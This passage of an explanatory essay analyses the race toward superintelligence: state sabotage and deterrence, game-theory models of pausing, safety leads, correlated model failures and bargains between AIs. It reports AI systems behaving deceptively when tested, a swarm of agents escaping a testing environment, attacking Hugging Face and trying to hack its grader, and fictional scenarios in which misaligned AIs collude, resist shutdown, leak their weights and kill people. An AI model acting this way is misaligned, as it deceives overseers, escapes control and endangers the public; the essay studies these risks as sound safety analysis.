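2. If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60 per cent).
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

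Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a plausible argument can still be more likely to fail than succeed.

Sabotage is hardest to time against a short, secret transition driven by software. The leader would use chips it already had, perhaps only moving computing power from its customers to its researchers, so satellite images might show no new buildings. There is also no obvious point at which AI research becomes intolerable to rivals, so the leader could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Even METR needed Anthropic's help to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. Spies might obtain better documents than METR could publish, but they would have the same difficulty interpreting them.

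On the other hand, each month of delay hurts the leader more when the transition is short. Spoiling a three-month training run would use up a quarter of a one-year interval. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI companies are easy to spy on, since one unknown flaw in a phone or messaging program may be enough. Training runs are also unpredictable, so the victim may mistake sabotage for bad luck. That makes sabotage safer for the attacker but weakens it as a deterrent, because a state that does not know it has been attacked has no reason to change its plans.

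A deterrent also has to be believable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. Neither led to an attack, so the examples show that states consider preventive war more readily than they start it. Rendall and colleagues add that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, but think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

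An attack that delayed American projects by six months could put China ahead unless it stopped too, because its best public model is about three months behind. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while continuing its own. He thinks a settlement is more likely if China also offers to limit its own AI. Sabotage could therefore lead to an agreement between comparable powers or to a war over who was allowed to continue.

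Some strategists would rather reduce the fear that leads to such attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay criticising MAIM, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons. They compare this to the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand. But hardened data centres would also protect a project seeking domination, so rivals might find these measures threatening.

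### Whether racing defeats itself

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race partly for safety. A leader two years ahead could spend six months making its AI safe and still be ahead, but one two months ahead could not. The longer lead would also let it press other states to accept safety rules. Rendall and colleagues object that this argument assumes China would not attack before the United States finished or refuse the rules afterwards. It also assumes that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety.

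*The Manhattan Trap* goes further and argues that the case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If both assumptions are true, a state that is losing the race has good reason to attack the leader. The leader could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could still win. But the case for racing assumes that rivals do understand the stakes, and such a large project is difficult to hide. If rivals think they can still win, the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.

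Secrecy therefore puts the leader in a difficult position, because rivals may keep up if they can steal its research and have more reason to use force if they can't. *The Manhattan Trap* identifies two further dangers. An AI able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the very rapid progress needed to gain such an advantage would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the AI remained obedient, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions, so a United States victory might not preserve American democracy.

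The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state believes the other will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better if q is above 1/9.

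That threshold is low because a state gains little by racing alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other state did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore largely about how governments value a risky victory. In another of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the US government considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build its own.

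The argument also has less force if governments come to understand superintelligence at different times. A state that expected its rival to understand later might race, hoping to finish first. An agreement would be easier to check if inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, as *The Manhattan Trap* expects. That is much harder in 2026 because the most advanced research takes place inside commercial companies, which use the same kinds of chips and many of the same models to serve customers.

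### Models of the race between states

Researchers have since tried to work out more exactly when restraint would benefit both sides. RAND published a model of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which states weigh the benefit of being first against the risks they see. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round game between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry less stable. Dangers that threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI, could make cooperation worthwhile.

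Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a moratorium directly. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and four quantities determine which choice is better:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, is how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be, where a safe victory is worth 1.
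- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unpredictable the race is. When it is high, even a large lead does not guarantee victory.

A state that races gains speed but has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, and catastrophe harms both states equally. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. If the other state pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

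C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. Applying both formulas to several cases gives these thresholds:

| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | W | σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal states) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
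| 50% (equal states) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% (equal states) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

In the first four rows, what happens between the two thresholds depends on trust, because each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. In the last row, the leader pauses between the thresholds but the follower races, since racing is its best chance of overtaking.

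Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest if governments fear catastrophe enough. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that this fear is growing. Public concern is weaker evidence of what a government would do in a crisis, as they partly acknowledge.

The speed of the transition enters the model through W, which includes how quickly winning brings a military advantage. If a short interval raised W from 0.7 to 1 for two equal states, catastrophe would have to seem about twice as bad before either would agree to pause (1.6 instead of 0.8). But the model has only one round, so neither state can watch the other and react, and the race ends when one state succeeds. A "pause" in the model is also temporary, and one of the two states still wins, only more slowly and in complete safety. The result therefore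 supports a careful race over a reckless one more directly than it supports a permanent ban.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines when a follower should act by simulating two competing economies under thousands of different assumptions. In some cases technology spread and the follower caught up, while in others a modest lead grew into extreme economic dominance, either because AI improved itself or because the leader kept reinvesting its profits. The follower gained most by intervening while the gap was small. Intervention generally had little effect once an intelligence explosion was under way, but it could still delay or prevent dominance that came from reinvestment. The simulations assume that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it.

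A follower therefore has the most influence early, when it has the least evidence of danger. If it waits until the leader's dominance is obvious, it may be too late to respond, but if it acts at the first sign of acceleration, it may start a conflict over a lead that would have disappeared anyway.

It is not clear that both superpowers are racing. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even allowed sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one. In a race, either state could lose to its rival, the two could go to war, or both could lose control to AI. AI also makes war by mistake more likely, because its military value is harder to judge than that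 of planes or missiles, which can be counted, and both sides may think they would win.

A longer RAND strategy paper advises the United States to keep its options open because so much is uncertain. It compares seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China and a verified global halt, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. One of the paper's five main uncertainties is whether any single actor can gain a decisive advantage. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AI advances.

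### One forecast of the outcome

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives probabilities for how the competition between states will end. It first estimates what the leading project will attempt, and then how likely each attempt is to avoid an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity or its permanent loss of power.

| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance of success |
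|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant state | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, about 17% |
| Several comparable states | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining 58 per cent is the probability of catastrophe. Fifty points come from failed attempts at dominance and about eight from failed attempts at a balance between states. An AI takeover counts as a catastrophe in the forecast however many AI systems take part, so the 25 per cent covers only worlds in which people still hold power.

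These are one person's judgements, and the ranking depends heavily on the second column of probabilities. The essay predicts that a bid for dominance would fail more often because a hurried project would neglect safety. If both attempts had an even chance of avoiding catastrophe, one dominant state would be about twice as likely as several comparable ones, at 33 per cent against 17. The forecast also makes little allowance for an attempt that changes halfway, as in one of the essay's scenarios, where rivals discover a secret project and force it to share control.

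### Lengthening the interval by agreement

States could also agree to slow the transition. Rendall and colleagues list *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, among the proposals for international limits on developing superintelligence. Such limits would give other states more time to detect a bid for dominance and respond to it.

An agreed limit on AI could also reduce the lead, because followers can catch up once the leader stops at that level. Catching up takes about a year in Gan's main scenario, so a limit that lasted several years would leave the two sides with similar AI. Similar strength may make the agreement more attractive to the follower. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a follower equal to the leader accepts a mutual pause once C reaches 1.6, while a follower with only a 12 per cent chance of winning does not accept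 until C reaches 3.6.

For the same reason, the leader gives up a real advantage, and may refuse unless it fears catastrophe or sabotage more than it values its lead. It also has to trust that the follower will not overtake it in secret. Delaney considers verification crucial, because a state that suspects cheating has a reason to break the agreement first. If inspectors took eight months to discover a secret project, the cheating state could gain up to eight months of progress at whatever speed AI then allowed.

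That speed would probably rise during a long pause unless the agreement also restricted research. Better algorithms would let a state that cheated build superintelligence with fewer chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect that building it will eventually be possible on widely available hardware. Some states would also be better able to break out than others. The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, so an agreement that equalized their AI but not their chips would still give the United States a head start if it collapsed.

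## The risk when one misaligned system leads

If rivals never agree to slow down, or an agreement collapses, a single AI system may end up far ahead of all others. The argument that this would be especially dangerous has four premises:

1. One AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. There is a substantial chance that the system is misaligned and that its developer does not find out in time.
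3. No other system is strong enough to restrain it.
4. Once it has the advantage, people cannot correct it.

If all four hold, one undetected mistake in one developer's training could permanently remove humanity from power. Engineers call this a single point of failure. With several comparable systems, the outcome would depend less on any one of them, though they might all fail in the same way.

### Finding the mistake in time

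Nuclear weapons, early defences and short lags all make a decisive advantage less likely. If a misaligned system gains one anyway, then almost by definition rivals cannot restrain it and people cannot switch it off. Much therefore depends on whether the developer notices the misalignment before then.

Tests may not reveal misalignment, since a misaligned system that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over. The computer scientist Charles Ofria saw a simple form of this in an experiment with simulated organisms. To limit how fast they multiplied, he had his program measure each new mutant in a separate test environment and delete any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test and resume afterwards. They did this without any ability to plan, whereas a superintelligence could deceive its testers deliberately.

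Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. This estimate is one researcher's judgement, and it covers worlds with many AI systems as well as those with one.

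Some misaligned behaviour appears early. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). It could still respond because the agents were nowhere near a decisive advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the entire internet. Developers can learn from incidents like this, but a system capable enough to wait for a better opportunity might not give them that chance.

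### Whether one developer's systems could check one another

The leading "system" may be thousands of copies and several versions of a model inside one company. If some of them could watch and restrain the others, the company might hold a decisive advantage without any misaligned AI holding it.

Bostrom thinks that if having several AIs helps with control, a single developer may be better placed to build them than competing developers, because it can keep them equally capable. But AIs from one developer are more likely to share a flaw. The developer also has little reason to give them different goals, since an AI with a goal other than the developer's would no longer be working entirely for the developer.

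The attack on Hugging Face is a bad sign for this kind of supervision. Amodei describes the agents as a fanatically devoted collective. They sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. However, a copy whose job is to report on the others might behave differently from a member of such a team.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also warns that AI may come to do much of the research that risk assessments rely on, so assessors should consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

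Earlier versions of a model are less likely than exact copies to share a goal that the newest version has just acquired, and developers have had longer to test them. But a fast takeoff makes them less useful as supervisors. At the recent pace of software progress in Davidson and Houlden's model, a three-month-old version is one doubling behind the newest. At their median pace for automated research, it is eight doublings behind, and matching the newest version would take 256 times as many copies. A supervisor can be somewhat weaker than the system it watches, because spotting a theft is often easier than planning one, but if the gap is large enough, it may not understand what it sees.

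### Spending a lead on safety

The main benefit of a large lead, as Aschenbrenner argued, is that the leader can pause to make its AI safe and still be ahead. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says that safe development requires the ability to make new capabilities safe, to judge how dangerous they are, and to hold back when necessary. A lead mainly makes it easier to hold back.

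Part of the control mechanism may be impossible to design or install until the rest of the AI is nearly finished. In one of Bostrom's examples, this work takes six months after the AI is otherwise functional. Suppose the closest rival skips this work and launches its own AI as soon as it functions. The lead is the time the rival needs to reach the point where the leader stopped.

| Lead | Control work the leader can finish before the rival launches | Result if the leader does all six months |
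|---|---|---|
| 2 months | One third | The rival launches an uncontrolled AI four months earlier |
| 6 months | All of it, with no time to spare | Both launch at the same time |
| 12 months | All of it, with six months to spare | The leader launches six months earlier |

A leader that is two months ahead has to choose between launching an AI with unfinished controls and letting a less careful rival go first. The risk grows with the number of rivals, because it takes only one to go ahead without safeguards. If ten rivals were close enough to overtake the leader and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of doing so recklessly, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one did.

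Only the work that has to wait until the AI is built uses up the lead. If the developer could do four of the six months' work while building the AI, a two-month lead would be just enough. How much can be done in advance depends on how closely early systems resemble the final one. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to understand dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. A leader therefore has a reason to save its lead until its systems are advanced enough to be worth studying, but waiting too long could be disastrous.

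### Safety measures that reduce performance

A safe AI may also be less capable than an unsafe one. In Bostrom's example, it runs a hundred times slower. A leader can accept such a handicap only if its capability lead is large enough, which depends on both its lead in time and the pace of progress. The table assumes a six-month lead and treats running a hundred times slower as equivalent to losing 99 per cent of effective compute.

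| Pace of progress | Leader's effective compute compared with its rival's | After the handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace (tenfold a year) | About 3 times | About 1/30 |
| Three years' progress in one year | About 30 times | About 1/3 |
| Ten years' progress in one year | 100,000 times | 1,000 times |

At the recent pace of progress, the leader would need a two-year lead to stay level with its rivals. A faster takeoff makes this handicap easier to overcome if the leader keeps its six-month lead.

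The handicap might be temporary, because the leader could use its slower AI until it found a control method that reduces performance less. If no such method exists, Bostrom suggests the leader could use the time to create enough global coordination, perhaps a singleton, to stop anyone from launching faster but less desirable AI. The alignment of the leader's own AI would then matter even more, since no competitor would remain.

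### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how competition affects safety. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

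score = c − s

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams choose their safety levels so that none could do better by changing its own level alone. If they all know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up:

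leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster. A lead of 1 allows complete safety. If e falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, because the runner-up is less willing to risk disaster to win.

The average lead is µ / (n + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join. The next table applies the model's formulas with e = 1.

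| µ | Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception in the table is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about capability, since a team that does not know it is behind has less reason to cut corners. This may not hold in real races, because rivals need information about each other to reach an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

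The results depend heavily on the assumption that only the first AI matters. Teams would have less reason to rush if coming second were nearly as good, and rushing would do less harm if others could contain a disaster. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas a real developer may underestimate it and take fewer precautions than the model predicts. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams need a certain amount of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. That need gives developers a reason to fix mistakes that customers notice, but much less reason to look for a hidden goal that does not affect the product.

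### How much of the lead a leader can use

Takeoff speed is not a variable in the race model, but it can affect µ, which measures how far apart the teams are compared with how far full safety would set them back. If faster progress shortens leads without speeding up safety work equally, µ falls and the risk rises. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, a fall in µ from 4 to 1 raises the risk from 23 to 67 per cent.

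Suppose that half of Bostrom's six months of control work is research that AI can speed up, and the other half is testing that takes people three months however fast the research goes. If research becomes ten times as fast, the control work takes 3.3 months. A six-month lead can shrink to 18 days if the competitors mostly use public discoveries, and the leader cannot finish the control work before they catch up. If the leader's discoveries stay secret and it remains six months ahead, it finishes with 2.7 months to spare.

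The leader also has to realise that it should stop. Anthropic warned investors on 26 October 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. If a developer needs two months to recognise the danger and the interval lasts one month, it will have superintelligence before it has considered a pause, so even a year's lead would not help.

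A ten-year interval gives the leader far more time to notice problems, but a six-month lead still allows only six months of extra safety work. If each of ten generations of models needed six months of this work, the leader would lose five years in total, and rivals that skipped it would overtake the leader during the second generation. The leader could stay ahead only if rivals took similar care or if most safety methods carried over from one generation to the next.

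### Whether a leader would slow down

Anthropic has made the most specific promise about what it would do with a lead. Its policy used to commit it to pause if it could not put the necessary protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with a more conditional one. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

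Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The commitment therefore doesn't require Anthropic to fall behind. In Bostrom's example, a developer with a two-month lead could end such a delay with at least two thirds of the control work undone. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

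The policy's definition of "highly capable" is tied to a research-acceleration threshold. Anthropic said in November that it had met this threshold, based on models it expected. Zinner notes that the company did not say when it expects those models and does not think Claude Mythos 5.2 meets the threshold. Even once such a model is imminent, clear evidence that no competitor is close will be hard to find, given that OpenAI matched Anthropic's best public model within days.

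OpenAI's promise applies whether or not the company is ahead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader measures were necessary (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *An Alien Mind*). This leaves OpenAI to decide when a delay is needed. Its pause in training after the Hugging Face attack is better evidence than the promise, because it shows that a leading developer will accept at least some delay without waiting for its rivals. But a pause after an embarrassing incident is much easier to justify than one before anything has gone wrong.

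Amodei proposes to slow progress across the industry in three steps. Anthropic has committed to taking only one of them alone, giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to what employees have. Limits on the rate of progress would require agreement first between companies in democratic countries and then between governments. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The American government has added to that pressure. Curi and colleagues report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not.

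All these statements come from a close race, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do with a lead of a year or more. Such a developer could delay for a long time without losing its lead, but it would also have more to gain from continuing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence.

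### When people use an aligned AI to seize power

Successful safety work would remove only one of the dangers of a large lead. Bostrom distinguishes the control problem of making AI do what its designers intend from the political problem of ensuring that the people it empowers use it for the common good. A developer far ahead of its competitors has more time to solve the control problem, but its leaders also have a better chance of using obedient AI to take over. People who did so would probably want at least some humans to survive and prosper, which a misaligned AI might not. To guard against such a takeover, Anthropic recommends that AI companies prevent even their chief executives and most privileged engineers from getting around the rules for using AI internally.

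## The risk when several misaligned systems compete

If no AI system gets far enough ahead to take over alone, the danger depends on how many of the competing systems are misaligned and how they treat one another and humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively consider competition among several systems safer than one dominant system, because some of them would probably share human values. They add that people might keep some influence even if most systems were misaligned, as small states do by joining alliances. Carlsmith is less reassured, because people could also lose power to many systems that cooperate, or that fight each other and ignore people.

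### How many aligned systems are enough

Suppose 20 equally powerful systems compete and each has the same chance of being aligned. The table shows the chance that humanity is safe if safety requires at least one aligned system, a majority (11 or more) or all 20. "Half correlated" means there is a 50% chance that the systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, and otherwise each system's alignment is independent.

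| Chance that each is aligned | Aligned systems needed | 20 independent systems | 20 half-correlated systems | One system, or 20 fully correlated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | At least one | 88% | 49% | 10% |
| 10% | A majority | Under 0.0001% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | All | Practically 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | At least one | Practically 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | A majority | 99.999% | 95% | 90% |
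| 90% | All | 12% | 51% | 90% |

When alignment is unlikely, having many systems helps only if a small minority of aligned systems can protect humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the number needed a "critical mass", and the result is very sensitive to its size. If each of 20 systems has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least two are aligned is 61 per cent. The chance of at least four is only 13 per cent, hardly better than trusting a single system, and the chance of at least five is 4 per cent. When alignment is likely, many systems are also safer than one if an aligned majority is enough to protect humanity. But if a single misaligned system can destroy everyone, 20 systems are much more dangerous than one, even if each has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned.

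The number of defenders humanity needs depends largely on technology. Bostrom imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but extremely expensive to protect against. In a world with many independent powers, one of them would probably release it eventually, whether by accident, in a war or in a blackmail attempt. If each power had an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing it in any year, the yearly risk would be about 5 per cent with five powers and 63 per cent with a hundred. The risk exists even if every AI obeys its owners. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that humanity could probably survive superintelligences under human control if there were only a handful, run by a few governments.

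*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that some conflict is unavoidable if even one of several AIs has an incentive to seize power. The conjecture extends a result about one AI and one human authority, and nobody has proved it for several AIs. Even if conflict occurs, the attempt to seize power may fail. Human societies contain criminals who would gain from seizing power, but the police and the rest of the population are usually strong enough to stop them.

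Aligned and misaligned systems may also differ in strength. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario with commentary, lists advantages for each. An aligned system can tell people the truth about itself, and if they believe it, they can give it more computing power. A misaligned system can break laws without asking permission and can use any technology that makes harm easier to cause than to prevent. One aligned system with plenty of computing power might therefore outweigh several misaligned ones, but only if people can tell which system is aligned.

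### Why systems may fail together

The 88 per cent figure assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. Bostrom warned in 2017 that AIs copied from the same template, or slightly modified versions of it, might all share a flaw in their controls. He thought open publication could make this more likely, because laboratories would reuse one another's code and algorithms instead of inventing their own.

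Costs push developers towards similar systems. Training a leading model is far more expensive than running another copy, so most organisations will use an existing model. Those that train their own have good reason to follow a method that has already worked, because a failed training run wastes a great deal of money. If AI then designs its own successors, it may pass its goals on to them. Developers may still train similar models further on very different data, but it is unclear whether that would change the models' underlying goals or only the tasks they perform.

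If systems tend to be aligned or misaligned together in this way, people will rarely have aligned systems to set against misaligned ones. Similar systems might also cooperate more easily and wait until they can all act at once, which would give people less warning. But even identical systems would be rivals if each wanted resources for itself, like two buyers who want the same house.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often today's models make the same mistakes, comparing more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guesses. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.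 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with accuracy in 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

Some of this agreement arises because almost all models are prone to certain wrong answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this in a study of 38 models. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models that produced the most similar text in a separate test scored 0.17, and the most different pairs scored 0.09. Variety roughly halved the shared failures but did not eliminate them. By this measure, even the most similar models were much closer to independence than to complete correlation.

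Other measurements look much worse. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 between the shortcomings of a group of frontier models across 62 tasks, and 0.84 after allowing for how hard each question was. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has correlation r, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

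effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and 20 are equivalent to only 1.3. Spiro contrasts this with human forecasters, whose correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 would make 20 of them equivalent to between 3 and 7 independent ones.

Spiro's figure for humans, however, comes from a different study. Even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors. If two of them correctly give an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, both are off by 70 points without sharing any flaw. The correlation of 0.77 therefore overstates how much the models have in common. The models were also from the GPT-4o generation, which is old by 2026 standards.

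Having one good system in a group may not be enough if people can't tell which one it is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5. The vote therefore missed a correct answer that at least one model had given on about 14 per cent of the questions. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right on more than 99 per cent. Similarly, if one of 20 AI systems were aligned, people might still follow the advice of the other 19.

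These studies all measure wrong answers, and a model can get a legal question wrong without seeking power. *Utility Engineering* (2025) is more relevant because it compares models' preferences. It found that these preferences become more alike as models grow, probably because developers train the models on much of the same text. This supports the expectation that models' values will be correlated, but the values they share could be good or bad.

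Correlation is not always harmful either. When alignment is unlikely, moving from independent to fully correlated systems lowers the chance that at least one is aligned from 88 to 10 per cent. But when alignment is likely, the same change raises the chance that all are aligned from 12 to 90 per cent. Variety is therefore valuable if a few aligned systems can protect humanity. If a single misaligned system would be fatal, it would be better for every developer to copy the safest known design.

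### Bargains between AIs

Competition among AIs does not by itself protect people. Bostrom points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them. Misaligned AIs with different goals may even share an interest in removing people first and dividing what they take.

War destroys resources, so two such AIs usually have something to gain from a deal. Suppose they could fight over resources worth 100, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the war would destroy 20. Fighting is worth 48 on average to the stronger AI and 32 to the weaker. Both would do better under any split that gives the stronger between 48 and 68 and the weaker the rest. They need not leave anything for people, whose share depends on how much damage they could do or on whether one of the AIs cares about them.

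The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario is a variation on one the group published in 2025. In one ending of the earlier story, the leading American and Chinese AIs both have goals of their own and secretly agree to support each other against humanity. Each persuades its government that the other country is preparing terrible weapons, and so gains money, factories and military authority. The AIs then propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed system will replace them. Officially, the new system wants both countries to flourish, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

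The AI Futures Project gives the American leader two domestic competitors in the later scenario, each only a month behind. One of them trains an aligned AI. The leader's misaligned AI, facing shutdown, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's misaligned AI. It later spreads its weights around the world and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. The two misaligned AIs estimate only a 10 per cent chance of taking over by force, so they negotiate with the aligned one. China's AI gets half of space, the leader's misaligned AI gets a quarter, and the aligned AI keeps Earth and the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

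People survive in the second story because an aligned AI takes part in the negotiations, which supports Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for many systems. But that AI accepts a smaller share than its strength would justify, because it cares about the people a war would kill and its opponents do not, so they can threaten war more convincingly. An aligned majority might make large concessions to a reckless minority for the same reason.

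Both stories are fiction by forecasters, so they show how such a bargain could work but are little evidence of how likely it is. The later scenario's author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, and Kokotajlo commented that the events seemed a bit too fast and optimistic.

AIs may also fail to reach or keep a bargain if they misjudge each other's strength or cannot commit to keeping it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects the same two problems between AI and people, and thinks misjudgement is especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. AIs might be better than people at solving these problems. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, they design an AI to enforce a treaty and chips that can run only that AI. Making enough of the chips takes almost a year, during which governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing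 power and the deal could collapse at any time.

### Losing control without a takeover

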